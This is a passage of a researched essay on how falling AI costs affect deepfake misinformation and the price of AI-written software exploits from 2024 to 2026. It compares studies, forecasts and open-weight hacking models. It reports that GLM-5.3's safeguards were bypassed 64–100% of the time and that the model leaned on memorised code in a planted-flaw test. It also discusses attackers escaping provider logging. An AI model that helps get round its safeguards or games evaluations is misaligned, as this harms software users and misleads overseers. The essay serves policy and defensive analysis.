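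For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, one buyer could have commissioned all 35 for $10,500. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire would have been about as easy to make with a human impersonator.

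Other counts found that cheapfakes were still far more common. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. In one Indian video, cutting the word "not" made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi seem to predict that his opponent would win.

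These figures support Carlyon's conclusion but not his reason. Propagandists often preferred conventional methods, as he had said, even though many could now have used AI for almost nothing. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it can't show that deepfakes had no effect. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be incomplete and mention a similar list with 133 entries.

OpenAI didn't open Sora to the public until December 2024, after the US election, so these elections were more a test of face swaps, voice clones and AI-generated pictures than of realistic video made from a written description. The results are good evidence that cheap fakes alone were not enough to mislead large numbers of voters in 2024, but weaker evidence about what better video can do.

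### Demand and distribution

Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect better video to make much difference, because they thought the bottleneck was getting people to see misinformation. AI reduces the cost of making it but not the cost of distributing it. If a fake costs $300 to make and $10,000 to distribute, cutting the production cost to $3 reduces the total by less than 3%.

They also argued that demand limits how far misinformation can persuade. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and accept even crude fakes that support them. Convincing someone who disagrees is much harder, however good the video is. More fakes therefore divide the attention of the same partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this argument applied best to close races in polarised countries, where the parties have similar means of reaching voters.

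Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, arguing in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-generated misinformation were "overblown". According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, one reason was that a more polished fake may look less authentic. Another was that personalised messages have little effect on most people, who don't pay attention to them. Simon and Altay repeated the judgement in *Generative AI and elections* during the 2024 election season. Their argument about personalisation concerned messages that people scroll past, so it doesn't settle how well a chatbot can persuade someone in a long conversation.

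Experiments with fake video have had similar results. Helmus describes a study with more than 7,000 participants, who were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw a fake video of it than if they read about it. But the video had only small effects on their attitudes. Another study found that deepfakes were no better than text or audio at persuading people that an invented scandal was real.

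None of this depends on deepfakes being expensive, so the fall in price doesn't refute it. A better objection is that cheap tools let new people make deepfakes. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that AI "increases the number of actors" who will try to make disinformation, as Ingram reported in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price may stop a teenager who wants to post a hundred fakes. DiResta still agreed that volume was not the main problem.

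Later work only partly supports the sceptics. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly used AI openly, or to promote someone, because hidden attacks on opponents carried legal and reputational risks. Whether people shared the result depended on its social context. The study contrasts these findings with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, citing Simon's group and Kapoor and Narayanan as examples. Its conclusion matches theirs that production cost was not the main limit, but it gives more weight to the risks to the maker. Cheaper models do not reduce those risks, although, like Kramer's fine, the risks mostly deter people whom the authorities can identify.

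### Where the price had mattered

Production cost was a real barrier where each fake could earn only a little or the target was a private person. Lost-pet scams and bulk identity fraud needed fakes that cost a few dollars, and people with few pictures online were hard to put into a video until models could work from one photograph. The high price of a good deepfake in 2021 was a reason to worry less about those harms, but only until the price fell.

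High production costs were never a good reason to dismiss frauds worth millions, or investment scams that use one clip on thousands of people. Sexual deepfakes of celebrities were common while the best video was still expensive, because their makers accepted lower quality. In politics, cheapfakes remained more common than deepfakes even after the price of synthetic video fell. Carlyon's forecast about politics held up through 2024, mostly for the reasons he gave that were unrelated to graphics cards.

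## 2024 to mid-2026: the price of a working software exploit

Writing a working software exploit took scarce experts days or weeks. An exploit that almost works is useless to an attacker, whereas a crude fake can still fool people. The argument that high production costs would limit misuse therefore looked stronger for exploits than for fake video or fraudulent email. But many attackers didn't use exploits at all, because a stolen password let them into the same systems for less money.

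### Why exploits were scarce

Some exploits target a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. Others target an N-day (some researchers say "one-day"), a flaw that the maintainers have disclosed and patched but that remains on machines nobody has updated. N-days are easier to exploit, because comparing the software before and after the patch shows roughly where the flaw is. Someone still has to work out what the patch fixed and how to exploit it.

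Exploiting a known software flaw used to take a while. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which 43 people with security expertise spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws. That is almost ten hours per flaw, or about $490 at $50 an hour.

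Zero-days for popular products cost far more. In 2019 the broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. A broker's buyer is also paying for secrecy and reliability, so the price is not a production cost. An attacker may get only one attempt (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*), so an exploit that works every time is worth much more than one that works occasionally.

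Defenders planned around this scarcity. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month and rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which helps administrators decide what to fix first. Its Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in an organisation, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues say such schedules were based on the assumption that turning a patch into an exploit takes weeks of expert work. If so, the security of millions of computers depended on that work staying slow and difficult.

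### What the NCSC expected

In January 2024, the UK's NCSC forecast that only well-equipped attackers would make sophisticated use of AI and that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

The NCSC emphasised data more than money as a barrier. It expected that attackers would have to train AI on high-quality examples of exploits or malicious software, and that only highly capable states might have enough of them. It also expected that writing exploits would continue to depend on human experts, so any limited benefit would probably go to attackers who were already capable. The NCSC's summary table doesn't quite fit this, because it lists a "moderate uplift (from low base)" in malware and exploits for novices, but only a minimal one for organised criminals.

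The forecast also assumed no significant breakthrough in AI. The NCSC wanted that assumption kept under review because a breakthrough could significantly affect zero-day exploits.

By May 2025, when it published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC thought that AI's most significant contribution to hacking would highly likely be finding and exploiting flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

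The NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. It judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would still be needed. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

### Known flaws for a few dollars

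The first widely discussed price for an AI-written exploit appeared three months after the January 2024 forecast. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in open-source software, more than half of them rated high or critical. GPT-4 had a published description of each flaw, a web browser, a search engine and the ability to run code. It exploited 13 of the 15 within five tries, and 40% of its runs succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none.

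The average run cost $3.52 in model fees. At a 40% success rate, that comes to $8.80 per successful run. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour, and concluded that the model was 2.8 times cheaper. They presented these figures as estimates meant to show a trend.

Both the model's cost and the human cost are uncertain. Some successful runs exploited the same flaw as another run, and an attacker needs only one working exploit per flaw. Five runs on all 15 flaws cost about $264, or $20 for each of the 13 that GPT-4 exploited. Stopping after the first success on each flaw would cost less. The human figure of half an hour is very short compared with the ten hours per flaw in the Linux project, although the Linux flaws were probably harder. Depending on the figures used, the model was anywhere from slightly cheaper to more than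 50 times cheaper than a person.

GPT-4 did much worse without the descriptions, when it had to find the flaws itself, and exploited only one of the 15. The runs were about as long as before, so they probably cost about as much, which would put the cost of that one exploit at roughly $264.

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf doubted that the model was writing exploits at all. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and linked from the official database entry. The agent could have found them with its search tool. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed. Nobody could check what the agent did, because the researchers withheld their prompts and code.

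If Rohlf is right, $8.80 was the price of finding and adapting someone else's exploit. That ability is still useful to an attacker who lacks the skill, but the figure is weak evidence of what a new exploit would cost. His objection was more about the models' ability than the price, and he limited it to "current state of the art models".

An earlier paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), avoided this problem by not telling the model which flaw to look for. It estimated that hacking a website cost $9.81 with the model, compared with about $80 for a human analyst, but the websites were practice sites with simple flaws.

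Ullah and colleagues tested their system, CVE-Genie, on a much larger scale. It gathers public information about a flaw, rebuilds the vulnerable software, writes an exploit, and writes a program to check that the exploit works. It reproduced 428 (51%) of the 841 flaws they ran it on, all published between June 2024 and May 2025.

CVE-Genie's reported average cost was $2.77 per flaw attempted, including failures. The whole project cost about $2,330, or $5.44 per working exploit. Like the GPT-4 agent, CVE-Genie could use published exploits when they existed. Many of its failures came from trouble installing old software, a step that attackers can skip if they are willing to test on their victims.

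A similar system a year later cost almost exactly the same per flaw, with a mean of $2.79 and a median of $1.34 (*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, 2026). One flaw in ten cost more than $7.70. The mean is the right figure for budgeting, because an attacker working through a long list has to pay for the expensive cases too. Claimed successes need checking, because when the researchers independently replayed 51 of them, they saw the claimed effect in only 36.

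### The price of a search

Finding an unknown flaw costs more because most attempts find nothing. The clearest accounts come from research on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. A flaw can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can measure what an exploit is worth by running it on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested ten AI models on 405 smart contracts that attackers had already exploited. Together the models exploited 207 of them. The researchers then ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, at a total cost of $3,476. GPT-5 found two new flaws, worth a combined $3,694.

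Each run cost $1.22, but only 2 of 2,849 runs found a vulnerable contract, so finding one cost $1,738 on average. The average exploit brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109. With that success rate as p, the earlier profit formula gives the same result: an average run earned about $1.30 and cost $1.22.

The margin was very thin. One flaw was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so missing either would have meant a loss. The costs also leave out the researchers' time and the work of hiding stolen money. But the search was crude, and Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker could first screen out contracts unlikely to be vulnerable. The $2,500 flaw would also have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier.

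The researchers worked only in simulation, but real attackers could also target the contracts. Four days after the model found the smaller flaw, someone else independently exploited it and took about $1,000.

The most quoted price of 2026 shows the same gap between the cost of one run and the cost of a whole search. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too capable at hacking to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost under $50.

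That run was one of about a thousand, which together cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight," because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed. An attacker with $50 to spend on OpenBSD could have paid for only two or three average runs and would almost certainly have found nothing as serious.

Suppose each run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw this serious, independently of the others. An attacker would then have a 63% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 runs, and would need about 3,000 runs, costing $60,000 at $20 each, for a 95% chance. The true odds could be much better or worse, because a single success is too little to estimate them precisely.

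The campaign also produced several dozen lesser findings. If there were 40, each cost at most $500. So the price of "a flaw in OpenBSD" could be $50, $500 or $20,000, depending on what one counts. An attacker with a particular target should budget for the highest figure, while one who will take any flaw in any program can spread the cost over everything the search finds.

None of these figures is the price of taking over a computer. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but doesn't give access to what is on it. The same team spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and found several important flaws. They thought the one they described in detail would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

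Mythos Preview did write exploits that gave complete control. One used a previously unknown flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but Carlini and colleagues don't give its price. They report that two others, for known Linux flaws, cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and that each was finished within a day. They chose these two as good demonstrations from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded, so the two may not be typical.

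The change in success rate may have mattered more. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng and colleagues reported a similar jump on a public test of 898 known flaws, where Mythos Preview exploited 157 as intended within two hours each, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The testers had switched off some defences, so real systems would be harder to exploit. A lower price per run barely helps an attacker when the model almost never succeeds, but a single release that succeeds often can bring the price of an exploit down from impractical to a few thousand dollars.

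### From patch to exploit in hours

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues tested the assumption behind patching schedules, that attackers need time to turn a patch into an exploit. They gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. It finished the first in just under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla released the version of Firefox containing that fix. The tests used Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would have needed more than these exploits to take over a computer through the full browser.

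They also gave it 21 Windows patches, without the source code. It found a way to crash the system using 18 of the patched flaws, at a cost of about $2,200. For eight of those, it also built exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The exploits cost a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. To use them, an attacker would need to have access to the machine already.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, compared with five of the other seven, so the ratings did not predict which flaws would be difficult for the model. The ratings are estimates of what attackers will do, and a crash in a laboratory doesn't prove them wrong. But if attackers used to leave a flaw alone because exploiting it took too much skilled work, its low rating may no longer be justified.

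Xiao and colleagues concluded that the binding constraint was now "just a few thousand dollars and API access", meaning paid access to the model over the internet. Their results don't fully support that, for two reasons. First, the $15,700 covers model fees but not the experts who built the test system, and they say an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Second, most attackers couldn't buy access to Mythos Preview. The best of Anthropic's public models, with its safeguards switched off, built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

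The prices in these studies cover quite different achievements:

| Study | Task | Result | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | Exploit a known flaw, given its description | 13 of 15 flaws | $3.52 per run | $8.80 per successful run, up to $20 per flaw |
| Ullah and colleagues, 2025 | Reproduce a known flaw from public information | 428 of 841 flaws | $2.77 per flaw | $5.44 |
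| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | Find and exploit an unknown flaw in a smart contract | 2 of 2,849 contracts | $1.22 per contract | $1,738 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2026 | Find an unknown flaw in OpenBSD | 1 serious flaw and several dozen others | Under $20 per run | Under $20,000 for the serious flaw |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | Turn a Windows patch into full control | 8 of 21 flaws | About $750 per flaw | About $2,000 |

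The prices in the last column rise from top to bottom because the tasks got harder. In 2024, GPT-4 probably could not have produced the Windows exploits at any price. Most of the studies don't report what the same work would cost if people did it. Carlini and colleagues say only that Mythos Preview took hours to write some exploits that professional testers would have expected to spend weeks on. At $50 an hour, three 40-hour weeks come to $6,000, so an exploit priced at $2,000 would cost a third as much. The larger gain is that an attacker no longer has to find and recruit one of the few people who can do the work.

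*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, predicted that AI would turn exploits into "a cheap commodity" and destroy the market for them. It also predicted that developers would receive a flood of confirmed bug reports, which should eventually improve their software. If so, defenders who use AI to search for flaws first will leave fewer for attackers, and each remaining one will cost more.

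### The first confirmed criminal uses

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminal groups were planning together to use it against many victims at once.

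Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model, though not Google's own. The code had the tidy style of a textbook, with many explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the program.

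Even with the exploit, the criminals first needed a valid username and password for each victim. Google worked with the tool's maker to get the flaw fixed, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The case confirms that criminals had the capability, but not that anyone was harmed. Nobody has reported what the exploit cost the criminals.

State-backed hackers also used AI on known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them, building a collection of exploits that would have been impractical to manage by hand.

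Evidence of attacks on real victims came later in the year. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations, using AI to break into systems and steal data while a person approved the AI's actions. In November, Google reported that an AI framework had turned flaws into working exploits in real attacks without human help (Arghire, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, 2026).

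### How the NCSC's forecasts held up

The January 2024 forecast was right about the period it covered. The flaws GPT-4 exploited that year were simple, and most already had public exploits. Google didn't identify an AI-developed zero-day until 16 months after the forecast period began to run out. Anyone still relying on the forecast in mid-2026 was applying it well after that period.

The NCSC's reasoning has held up less well. It expected attackers to need their own collections of exploits to train on, but Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic never specifically trained Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. As with faces and voices, the developer had paid the fixed cost, and an attacker would need only access to the finished model. The NCSC did acknowledge that such barriers might weaken.

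The May 2025 forecast was right that exploits would be central. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was "measurably changing" the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. The judgement that only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential is harder to assess. Criminals had an AI-developed zero-day within a year, but it fell far short of that potential because it required the victim's password.

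The NCSC's judgement about automation is more doubtful. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026) describes a framework that worked without the skilled people the NCSC had expected to remain necessary. *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes its use as the first fully autonomous cyberattack. Whether this contradicts the forecast depends on whether an attack on already patched flaws counts as "advanced", which the NCSC didn't define. Even if it does, "unlikely" means a probability of 25% to 35% on the scale British intelligence analysts use, so one such attack doesn't show that the estimate was unreasonable. But a defender who ignored the risk because it was "unlikely" would have been unprepared.

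## April to December 2026: who can afford the strongest hacking models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Attackers could therefore benefit from the model's low price per exploit only if they could get a comparable model elsewhere. The most likely source was an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

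### Lambert's estimate

Some people responded to the announcement by arguing against open-weight models in general. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied within days in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) that far fewer people could run such a model than download it.

To estimate the model's size, he started from the leading closed models, which he put at 3 to 5 trillion parameters. Mythos Preview cost five times as much to use as Anthropic's Opus, and he guessed that this was partly because it was about twice as big, so he assumed 8 trillion parameters. Running a model of that size would take roughly 100 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, at "something like $10K a day", or about $4 per GPU-hour. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 of them hold one byte for each parameter.

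Lambert said his estimates "should not be taken as ground truth". He also named two large uncertainties in his wider argument: how much specialist knowledge had gone into training Mythos Preview, and how much software defenders could repair while only they had access to it. He accepted that "many" attackers could still pay. The $25 million that fraudsters took in Hong Kong in 2024 would have paid for almost seven years of his server. That price keeps out hobbyists and small gangs, but an established criminal business could afford it.

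He also gave reasons unrelated to the price of computing. A model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and Anthropic's was probably hard to copy. He expected open models to take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a capability that had appeared inside a closed lab, which would give defenders time. He added that earlier alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had faded. But he thought open models could stay fairly close to the best closed ones in coding, because so much code is public, and he asked researchers to measure whether they were keeping up in cybersecurity.

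### What small models could already do

Attackers might not need a very large model for every step. AISLE, an AI security company, tested how much of Mythos Preview's published analysis cheap models could repeat. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight of them the single FreeBSD function that contained the flaw Mythos Preview had exploited, along with a note on where its input came from. All eight identified the flaw, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and although one small model explained the whole mechanism, another classified the code as secure.

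Fort acknowledged that the test did not show that open models could find and exploit such flaws from start to finish. It is much easier for a cheap model to find a flaw in one suspicious function it has been given than to search a large program for flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the test to asking the models how a lockpick might work without having them make one. People discussing the test in public often claimed more than AISLE had.

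False alarms make the larger search expensive. A critic gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on the corrected code three times each, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. The $0.11 model did so every time, so it gave the same answer for the flawed and corrected code.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions of 2,000 tokens each. The cheapest model can read them all for $2.20. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, and an expert paid $50 an hour needs 30 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the checking costs $12,500. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost at most $20,000, which is not much more. A model that costs more to run can therefore cost less overall if it checks its own findings.

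AISLE replied with a simple scanner that it ran over whole codebases without telling the models where to look. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a model of 3.6 billion active parameters, and also found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. So cheap models can do some of the searching, but the cost of a useful search still depends on how many false reports somebody has to check.

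In June, the research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The evidence that it was better at finding flaws was weaker. Serious flaws disclosed at 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the curl software library, which other AI tools had already examined. AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed curl flaws, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

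AISLE's argument holds up fairly well for finding flaws, but its experiments don't show that the argument also holds for writing exploits. An attacker could use cheap models to search for flaws and pay for a strong model only when there is a flaw worth exploiting.

### Open models catch up

In June the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working independently and cost roughly half as much to run. Ten days after the release, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that restricting access to the best closed models no longer kept their capabilities from attackers.

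The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found GLM-5.2 to be further behind the best closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On the longer attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

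Both of those closed models came out before Mythos Preview, so Uren's conclusion was premature. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. AISI's simulated network also had no defenders.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The ExploitBench comparison is more informative because Epoch AI considers CyberGym too easy to separate the best models.

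GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. If each scenario was run equally often, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most 23% of its runs. Epoch AI lists a 29.2% success rate for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, so GLM-5.3 was probably still somewhat weaker.

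Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests of how well models find flaws. It had planted flaws in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had used its memory of the original code. This memory can help a model find planted flaws, but not flaws that were already in the original.

Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a stake in the comparison, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its tasks.

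By December the remaining doubt about GLM-5.3 mattered less. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Closed models it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
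| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on a long attack | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | The best on Epoch AI's combined index 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Mythos 5, released in June 2026 | About 5 months |

The GLM-5.3 estimate comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the rise from one row to the next doesn't mean that open models fell further behind. AISI thought the gap had stayed about the same since July.

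Lambert correctly forecast a delay, though it fell at the short end of his range. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, and GLM-5.3 had come close to matching Mythos Preview in less than five months. Lambert counted from when a capability existed inside the lab, so both intervals would be somewhat longer by his measure.

### A server by the day or a model by the token

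Lambert's figure of $10,000 a day covers exclusive use of the whole server. Most users of open-weight models instead send requests to a hosting company and pay by the token.

Sharing is cheaper because of how the hardware works. To produce each token, the GPUs have to read a large part of the model from memory. While they have those parameters loaded, they can apply them to many users' requests in almost the same time as to one. A customer alone on the server pays for all the capacity and leaves most of it idle, while a host divides the bill among many customers. One such host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

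AISI's attempts at the simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens each. It calculated what a run of that length would cost at the developers' advertised prices, and what each model spent on tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time:

| Models compared | Cost of 100 million tokens | Cost per task that both solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | About $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
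| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | About $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token and 45 times cheaper per solved task. The per-task figure better measures what an attacker saves, but it covers only tasks that V4-Pro could reliably do. On the long attack, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best even when it came out. V4-Pro's $1.19 run therefore could not replace an $85 run that got further. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its actual bills may have differed.

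These prices change who can afford a model of the size Lambert had in mind. If a host charged five times the Opus price, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $425. The host would need to sell about 24 such runs a day to cover a server's $10,000 daily rent, but an attacker who wanted one run would pay only about 4% of that rent.

Epoch AI tested this kind of purchase in the autumn. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For each of six Firefox releases, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It had up to 48 hours and used about $1,000 of computing per release. Two days on Lambert's server would have cost $20,000.

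Anthropic's Firefox tests of Mythos Preview had used only the browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 also got through the browser's other protections, though for the most recent versions it needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27.

The $1,000 excludes most of what the project cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, or at least $16,700 for each release they broke. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person could not have paid for this preparation. However, the preparation is a fixed cost, so a criminal who sells the finished tool can spread it over many buyers. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about another $100,000 of spending.

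Lambert may have been right about what the server costs. But he was wrong to treat access to such a server as the limit on who could use the model, and to say that people could not run leading systems through "self-service cloud portals". By October, anyone with a payment card could pay by the token to use a nearly comparable model.

### Privacy and the fear of being logged

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks that hosting companies' ability to record what customers ask for had restrained attackers more than price had. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that even attackers who set up fake accounts and got round a closed model's refusals left a record of their methods and targets. If defenders later discovered the operation, that record could expose all of it.

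Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no such record with a provider. A provider can't suspend the user's access or withdraw the model, and the user can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Saxe wrote that GLM-5.2 would run "in a warehouse somewhere" on eight H200s, Nvidia GPUs with more memory than the H100, and that compressed versions would need less hardware.

At Lambert's rate of about $4 per GPU-hour, renting eight GPUs costs around $800 a day, although H200s probably cost somewhat more. One 100-million-token run of GLM-5.2 costs $46 through a host. An attacker who makes one run a day therefore pays about $750 more per day for the privacy of a rented server. At 17 runs a day, renting and using a host cost about the same, if the server can handle that many runs.

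Adding the expected loss from exposure to the cost of each attempt brings Saxe's argument into the profit formula. If each run carries a 1% chance that the host's records expose an operation worth $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per run, more than 20 times the price of the tokens. Privacy is then worth $800 a day even to someone who makes a single run. A teenager with little at stake has less reason to pay for it.

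Renting the GPUs would weaken the protection, because the company that owns them knows who is paying. Saxe expects criminals to solve this by selling each other access to open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Such a market would keep costs low by sharing them, and would reduce the risk of exposure to the authorities. But the seller could still read customers' prompts, and might cheat the customers or be arrested.

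Some attackers had used logged models anyway. Saxe cites Anthropic's reports of hackers who used Claude, which Anthropic could write because it could see what they were doing. This is consistent with his claim that fear of exposure had helped to limit such use. The limited use of DeepSeek's V4 models is harder to explain, and it surprised a reader who replied to him, because the models were already powerful and open. The reader suspected that they were difficult to run privately and that outside hosts were risky because of monitoring. That fits Saxe's view, but it also suggests that the difficulty of running a server still matters.

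Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that a host may do little to stop hacking while it is happening. No provider, including Z.ai, blocked any of the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise. But Saxe was writing about records that come to light afterwards, and the experiment could not test whether such records deter criminals.

It is still unclear whether his claim is right. If it is, attackers should have moved to private copies after June and attempted more than before, but defenders are least able to see private use. Open models also became more capable over the same months, so a rise in attacks could be due to either privacy or capability.

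### Lambert's reassessment

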